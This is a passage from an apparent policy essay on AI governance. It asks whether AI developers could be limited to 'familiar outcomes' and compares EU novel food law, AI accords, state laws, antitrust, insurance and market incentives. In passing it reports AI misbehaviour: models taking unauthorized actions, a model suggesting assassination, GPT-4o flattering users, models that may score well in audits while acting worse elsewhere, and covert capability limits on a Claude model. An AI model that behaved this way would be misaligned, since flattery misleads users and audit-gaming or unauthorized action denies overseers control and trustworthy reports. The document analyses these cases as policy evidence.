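The hardest part is probably testing whether an outcome is familiar. A regulator could ask a panel of citizens, but disagreement among them alone wouldn't show that an outcome is unfamiliar, since people have disagreed about abortion and the death penalty for centuries.

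### A law that defines novelty by a date

European food law has a simpler test. Under *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2015), a food is novel if people in the EU did not eat it to a significant degree before May 15, 1997, when the first version of the law took effect. Companies can't sell a novel food in the EU until the authorities approve it. Sales records from before the cutoff can often settle whether a food is novel, so officials don't have to decide whether it seems strange.

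The test is easy to apply but crude. Hermann (2009), in *The impact of the European Novel Food Regulation on trade*, lists plants that people in the Andes have long eaten. The authorities let companies sell maca, a Peruvian tonic, without an assessment but required one for yacon, a root that people eat raw. The decision depended on whether Europeans had eaten the food by the cutoff date, however long people elsewhere had eaten it. The original law also didn't define "a significant degree" of consumption, and earlier use as a dietary supplement didn't count.

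For AI, a cutoff date would flag some new outcomes that nearly everybody would welcome, such as wiping out malaria. It would also miss some that people still disagree about, such as the effects of social media on teenagers, because they are more than ten years old. A date could therefore serve only as a first filter, and somebody would still have to judge the new cases. Food regulators can do this with studies of composition, toxicity and allergies, but no laboratory test can show how much the possible feelings of a piece of brain tissue should matter.

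The EU law applied to importers as well as European producers, so a company that obeyed it didn't lose European customers to competitors that were exempt. But it gave an advantage to companies that could afford the approval process. The American company Morinda applied to sell juice from the noni fruit, which Polynesians have long used as food and medicine. Officials first rejected the application, then approved it in June 2003 after Morinda produced extensive safety evidence. The approval covered only Morinda's juice, so for a while the company had a unique position in the market.

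In 2018, the EU made approvals cover every seller by default, although an applicant can ask for up to five years' protection of its data. Earlier studies had found that approval took more than three years on average, so the reform also moved all safety assessments to a single European agency to speed up the process. Varacca, Soregaroli and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of the EU's novel food regulations on firm investment decisions*, analyzed 326 applications under the old and new rules. Applications rose sharply after the reform, but approval became less likely and no faster. Under the new rules, private applicants from outside the EU with extensive novel-food experience had a better chance of approval, so the law seems to have favored experienced companies more than European ones.

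Varacca and colleagues also explain why such a rule can discourage products that it would have allowed. A company that can't recover its costs if the authorities refuse approval, and that can wait for more information, needs more than a small expected profit. In simplified form, it goes ahead only if

PB ≥ hI,

where P is the chance of approval, B is the value of the product if approved, I is the cost of research and approval, and h is a number greater than 1 that rises with uncertainty about the rules. Suppose that B is $100 million, I is $35 million and h is 1.5. The company needs an expected value of at least $52.5 million. It applies if the chance of approval is 60%, but not if it is 50%, although it would still make $15 million on average. A rule on unfamiliar outcomes might discourage even more, because companies would find it harder to predict how officials would judge a moral question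 than a toxicity study.

Many of the foods that the EU's law held up were legal in Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, and exporters tended to focus on those markets instead, according to Hermann's paper, as quoted in NutraIngredients' *Novel foods rules harm development, report* (2009). Hermann relied partly on press releases and conversations with traders, and didn't measure how much business Europe lost. But the EU has kept the law for almost 30 years, which is good evidence that a large, rich market can maintain a common rule on novelty when the forbidden products, such as unusual fruits, bring little wealth or power.

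### What the existing measures limit

Current agreements and laws on advanced AI rely mostly on disclosure and safety checks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent agreement. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

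- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

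The signatories will also meet regularly to set safety standards, and they wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now the Accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The Accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because each lab can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but wouldn't change this. The Accord could still make AI safer if its audits improved safety research, although the labs would again respond by going faster. If the audits made that research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%, or to 63% if the labs didn't speed up. Gan doesn't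 model how well the audits would work.

The Accord would do even less for a company restricted to familiar outcomes. It leaves each signatory free to bring about whatever it likes, apart from hacking and similar dangers, which are familiar wrongs. But its auditors and regular meetings would be useful if the companies ever agreed to limit themselves to familiar outcomes.

State laws in the United States are binding but mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). They must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million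 for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025, it has banned a short list of practices, including social scoring and manipulation that causes serious harm. People already know how to judge most of these. The ban on using AI to read workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, comes closer to a limit on unfamiliar outcomes. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and fines for banned practices can reach 7% of worldwide sales. But the rules can soften under pressure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying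 many of the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, until as late as December 2027, to ease the burden on business.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the broadest of these agreements but also the vaguest. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

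| Measure | Limits outcomes? | Limits speed? | Main requirement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Only hacking and similar dangers | No | Internal controls and outside audits | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Disclosure | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Disclosure | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | Disclosure, plus audits from 2028 | From January 2027 |
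| EU AI Act | A short list of banned practices | No | Bans and risk management | Yes |
| Paris Call | No | No | Testing and shared warnings | No |

Of the four requirements, these rules do best on detection. Incident reports, whistleblower protections and the Illinois audits could all help to enforce a limit on outcomes if a legislature passed one. The penalties vary widely. In the example above, the company that breaks the limit would earn back New York's $1 million fine in less than two days. Under the EU's scale, a company with $20 billion in worldwide sales could face a fine of up to $1.4 billion, which would outweigh a year's gain of $200 million even if officials caught only one breach in four. Coverage is incomplete because none of the agreements includes China. The rules also lack any test of familiarity.

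### Would competitors be allowed to agree?

Companies could try to agree on a limit without waiting for a law, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In September 2026, Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and an exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, said people should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Speaking personally, he argued that they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

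Companies also risk being sued for slowing down together. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), a September lawsuit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another doubted that the agencies could legally weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding among its members by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures,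 and the Court rejected the argument. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts in its summary, so their answers are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

A limit on unfamiliar outcomes would probably be harder to defend than joint safety testing. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. An agreement never to sell the pain implant would be an agreement on output, and patients who wanted the implant could complain that the companies had conspired to withhold it. This is another reason a limit on products would probably have to come from a legislature.

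### The case against a common rule

Ferguson's worry about incumbents applies to laws as well as private agreements. A large company can pay lawyers and auditors and wait years for an answer, as Morinda could, while a start-up may run out of money first. Legislators can exempt small companies, as New York does with its $500 million threshold, but then a small company with access to a powerful AI could sell the kind of strange product that large ones must avoid. Having fewer labs would slow the race in Gan's model, but it would not help customers who face higher prices.

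Work can also move abroad. Like the food law, a rule on what companies may sell in a country covers foreign sellers too, so it protects restricted firms in their home market. It can't protect them in other countries, where an unrestricted rival can still earn money to fund its research. Software also crosses borders more easily than food, so a customer whose own country bans a service may be able to buy it from a provider in another.

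Open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, are even harder to control. A government can stop a company from releasing one, but it can't recall copies people already have, and users can retrain those copies to remove their limits. In Gan's model, publishing all findings at once slows the labs, but Gan acknowledges that the findings would also reach foreign rivals. So a policy that slowed the race between labs could also make a limit on outcomes much harder to enforce.

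The rule could also block changes that people would welcome. Hermann found that the EU had approved 34 novel foods by the end of 2008, but only four of the approvals were for traditional foods. The EU approved dried baobab pulp 11 years after its novel foods law took effect. It refused the sweet plant stevia, which people used safely elsewhere, then allowed sweeteners made from it in 2011.

Europe could correct mistakes of this kind partly because the rest of the world didn't follow its rule. Since 2018, companies have been able to use a simpler procedure for a traditional food if people in at least one country outside the EU have eaten it safely for 25 years. Under a worldwide rule, there would be no such country, and regulators would have only small trials to learn from. Applying a common rule more widely protects restricted firms better from their rivals, but it also makes it harder to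 find out that the rule has forbidden something good.

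## Could restricted systems win customers on their merits?

A restricted firm would not need a law or agreement to protect it if customers preferred its products. Some alignment researchers hope safety work can pay for itself this way, and there is now some evidence on how customers, courts and insurers treat safer and riskier AI.

### Alignment windfalls

An alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax, is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to raise its own profits within 3 to 12 months. A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind people prefer. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, not yet tuned for public use, once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI. Few businesses would have bought that version, so the training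 that made GPT-4 safer also made it easier to sell.

Elicit, an AI research assistant, is closer to conservative planning. It splits a research task into small steps modeled on established procedures, such as systematic reviews of published studies. Its users stake their reputations on the results, so its developers argue that these users need a tool whose reasoning they can follow. Restricting a system can also directly improve its performance, as staying close to human play did in Diplomacy.

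A restriction that brings a commercial benefit can last even if it doesn't put the careful firm ahead. All the leading developers now train their models on human feedback, so none gains much on the others by doing it, but none has a reason to stop. A limit on unfamiliar outcomes would last under the same conditions. The danger is that rivals will copy only the profitable part. A competitor could offer Elicit's checkable steps for routine questions and still sell whatever strange products its AI came up with.

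### Has competition made AI more aligned?

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks that windfalls are already common. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he argues that the pressure to release new models has also pushed companies to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, flattery, sabotage and other misbehavior. A separate model then scores the conversations. Over 2025, the misalignment scores of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell sharply while the models' capabilities rose.

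These scores are encouraging, but they don't show that competition was the cause. Rinehart offers no data on sales or customers, and the improvement could also have come from better techniques, the companies' own worries or fear of regulation. Elon Musk's company xAI competes in the same market, but Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether". By contrast, in El and Zou's simulated contests, training models to win over an audience made them less aligned.

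Petri also comes from Anthropic, and Rinehart supports its value mainly by citing Jan Leike, who now leads alignment there. Leike welcomed having "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that developers can raise step by step. Goodhart's law applies when developers optimize a score this way, so a model may do well in an auditor's conversations while behaving worse elsewhere. Within months of the article, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to stop some training because their models had taken unauthorized actions. Rinehart had acknowledged that the trend might not hold for much more capable systems.

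Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies become safer mostly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. If so, limiting unfamiliar outcomes would be a bad idea because it stops people from trying. But this works only if people can recognize a mistake afterward, and they may never be able to do that with something like the hypothetical pain implant.

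### When does a limit pay for itself?

Suppose a restricted product earns its maker 100 a year. An unrestricted one earns 110, but each year it has a chance p of a failure that costs 1,000. Its expected earnings are 110 − 1,000p, so the restricted product is the better choice if p is above 1%. If the firm goes bankrupt after losing 300, it bears only 300 of the cost. Its expected earnings from the unrestricted product are then 110 − 300p, and the restricted product is better for the firm only if p is above 3.3%.

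| Yearly chance of failure | Restricted product | Unrestricted, if the firm bears the whole loss | Unrestricted, if bankruptcy caps the loss at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 105 | 108.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 107 |
| 2% | 100 | 90 | 104 |
| 3.3% | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| 5% | 100 | 60 | 95 |

Between 1% and 3.3%, the firm gains by dropping the limit while society as a whole loses. At 2%, the unrestricted product causes 20 a year in expected damage, of which the firm bears 6 and its victims and creditors bear 14.

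Even a firm that bears the whole loss from a failure may wait a long time for the restriction to pay off. If the yearly chance of failure is 2%, an unrestricted rival has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. In that case the rival will have earned 100 more than the restricted firm and will look better run, so the restricted firm may lose its investors even if it judged the odds correctly.

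The calculation also assumes that the restricted product never fails. If it has a 1.5% yearly chance of the same failure, the unrestricted product's chance has to exceed 2.5% for the limit to be worthwhile. The limit's value therefore depends on how many costly failures it would prevent.

### Waymo and Cruise

The self-driving car industry shows how expensive a failure can be. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on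 Cruise.

News reports put Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million, a tiny fraction of the value of the business. Losing its permits and the regulators' trust hurt the company far more.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had expanded more gradually. By April 2025, it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re compared 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with human driving and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

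This comparison fits the idea that safety helps a company compete, but it involves only two companies, and they differed in other ways. Alphabet could afford years of losses, and General Motors also blamed rising costs and competition for its decision. Cruise might have survived the crash if it had been more open about it. Waymo has made mistakes too. It recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses, and it kept growing afterward.

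A taxi ride is also a familiar outcome, and both companies needed a permit to offer one. A company that sells a chatbot or a new kind of medical advice software often needs no permit, so regulators have less power to punish it quickly.

### Lawsuits over AI failures

Such companies do face lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight other states followed in October, and the company also faces more than a dozen private suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

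According to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents, reportedly including records of safety incidents. So Anthropic is being investigated despite its reputation for caution.

If these cases end in large penalties, failures will become more expensive, and safer systems will be worth their cost even when failure is less likely. But restricting a system to familiar outcomes wouldn't by itself prevent a familiar wrong such as encouraging suicide, so its maker could face the same lawsuits. Courts are also used to compensating people for injuries they can recognize, and it would be much harder to sue over an outcome that nobody knows how to judge.

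### Why insurance doesn't yet reward a limit

In principle, insurance could turn a small chance of a big loss into a yearly cost. In the example above, full cover against a 2% chance of losing 1,000 would cost at least 20 a year, leaving the unrestricted firm with 90, compared with 100 for the restricted firm. But the unrestricted firm can lose only 300, and cover for that costs about 6, so it would buy full cover only if the law required it.

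The insurer would also have to know which firms were riskier. Suppose half the firms are restricted and never fail, the others have a 2% chance of failure, and the insurer can't tell them apart. It charges each firm 10, so the restricted firms earn 90 and the unrestricted ones earn 100, which puts the restricted firms at a disadvantage again.

So far, many insurers have tried to avoid the risk from AI. Ordinary business policies used to cover losses from AI because they didn't mention it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. The broadest excludes injuries and damage "arising out of" any system that learns from data and can create content such as text, images or code. Insurers worry partly because one faulty AI inspection system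 could approve thousands of defective products before anyone noticed. They also have few past losses to base prices on.

*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these forms. Nobody will know how widely they apply until customers renew their policies. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) says the government should help develop a proper market for AI insurance. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

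A broad exclusion gives a restricted system no advantage, because it covers cautious and reckless generative AI alike. It does leave the business that uses the AI with the losses, which gives that business a reason to choose a safer supplier. But that reason is weaker if the supplier has promised to pay for them. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering disclosed such promises with no upper limit.

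AI insurance may develop the way insurance against hacking did. About twenty years ago, insurers excluded hacking from their ordinary policies and then built a large market in separate ones. Many now ask about a customer's security before setting a price. AI insurers could similarly charge less to cover a system with strict limits. But they would need records of past losses to know how much less, and hardly any exist for unfamiliar outcomes.

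The largest disasters may be uninsurable. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) reports that Anthropic told investors its insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" that AI incidents could cause. If an AI system caused a million deaths, the loss would be $13 trillion at $13 million per death, roughly the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses to value a life saved. That is more than 13 times the $965 billion that Fortune (2026) gave as Anthropic's value in June. Even if victims could seize the whole company, its owners would bear less than a thirteenth of the loss, so a safeguard would be worth its cost to them only if the chance of disaster were more than 13 times as high as the chance that would justify it for society.

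In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts who was most exposed to AI risks and who was most responsible for reducing them. The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch gives the responsible parties poor incentives.

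### How customers reacted to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is a good recent test of whether customers reward a company for restraint. Consumers reacted quickly, and on February 28, 2026, Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store. The day after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% and one-star reviews by 775%, according to Sensor Tower figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*.

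These percentages are increases from a low base. If one user in 1,000 normally uninstalls the app on a given day, a rise of 295% means about four in 1,000 did. ChatGPT was still second in the store, and OpenAI had recently reported 900 million weekly users. 9to5Mac reported that Claude had also entered the top ten two weeks before the dispute peaked, after Anthropic's Super Bowl ads criticized the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT.

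Many business customers reacted the other way. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, the company's executives said in March court statements that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. They said more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries. One partner had switched to a rival's model, costing the company more than $100 million in expected business, and another customer had halved a $10 million contract. The dispute had also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial firms. Anthropic was asking a court to intervene, so its executives had good reason to stress the losses.

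Anthropic's annual revenue rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, nevertheless rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, credits the company's coding tool first and the support that followed the dispute second. By November, the rate had reached $81 billion, though Anthropic warned that growth might slow, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. The commercial losses executives specified in March total about $300 million, or 1% of the April rate. Anthropic could clearly afford the dispute, but these figures don't show whether it gained or lost overall.

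The consumers who switched got the same chatbot Anthropic had sold the week before. They were responding to how the company would let an army treat other people, so harm to outsiders can sometimes affect sales. But politics or publicity may have influenced them as much as the limits did, since the Pentagon had agreed to similar limits with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). A public fight with a president also attracts far more attention than a company's quiet decision not to make a strange product.

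### Limits that customers run into themselves

Customers are less enthusiastic about limits on their own use. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on what it would do for AI researchers and developers, disclosed only deep in a 319-page safety document. Some researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it soon backed down (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Much of the anger was about the secrecy, which suggests that a restricted firm should at least announce its limit. Two months earlier, heavy users had complained just as loudly when Claude began to put less effort into each answer by default, a change unrelated to safety.

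OpenAI's users have objected to both too little and too much restraint. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter people so much that many called it unusable, and the company withdrew the update after a week. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model later that year, users objected, and it brought the old one back for paying customers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that Sam Altman then said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health and promised a version with more of the personality people had liked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes how some users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o also demanded that OpenAI remove safety mechanisms and restrictions on the model's behavior.

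These users wanted a product that they felt served them well. They rejected flattery once it annoyed them and restrictions once they became inconvenient. A system restricted to familiar outcomes would please them only when the unfamiliar outcomes it avoided were ones they disliked.

### What would a buyer be paying for?

Benefits sell more easily when they go to the buyer, as car safety shows. For decades, Volvo has advertised the features that protect the people in its cars, and buyers have paid for them. Pedestrians don't choose the car that hits them, and in 2003 the European Union passed a law requiring carmakers to make new models less dangerous to them. A restricted AI system would often protect those who, like pedestrians, don't choose the product. Patients who buy the hypothetical pain implant, for example, would get relief from their pain but wouldn't feel any suffering in the brain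 tissue.

Buyers also can't easily check that a system is restricted. They could look up a robotaxi's crash rate in public records, but there is no similar count of the unfamiliar outcomes an AI system has avoided. An outside auditor could certify the restriction if someone first found a workable test of familiarity.

The break-even calculation is also less favorable for this kind of limit. In the earlier example, the implant brings in $250 million a year more than the new molecule that the restricted company sells. If that whole difference is profit, and a public verdict against the implant would cost its maker $5 billion in refunds, lawsuits and lost trust, the restricted company comes out ahead when the chance of such a verdict is above 5% a year. But if people never reach a verdict, the limit loses money every year.

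The most likely customers are organizations that have to justify their decisions to others, such as hospitals, banks and government agencies. A hospital might pay extra for a system whose results its doctors can always explain to a patient or a judge. But the hospital's aim is to avoid complaints and surprises. If its competitors used the pain implant for ten years without either, it would probably start to offer the implant too, even if nobody had worked out what the tissue feels.
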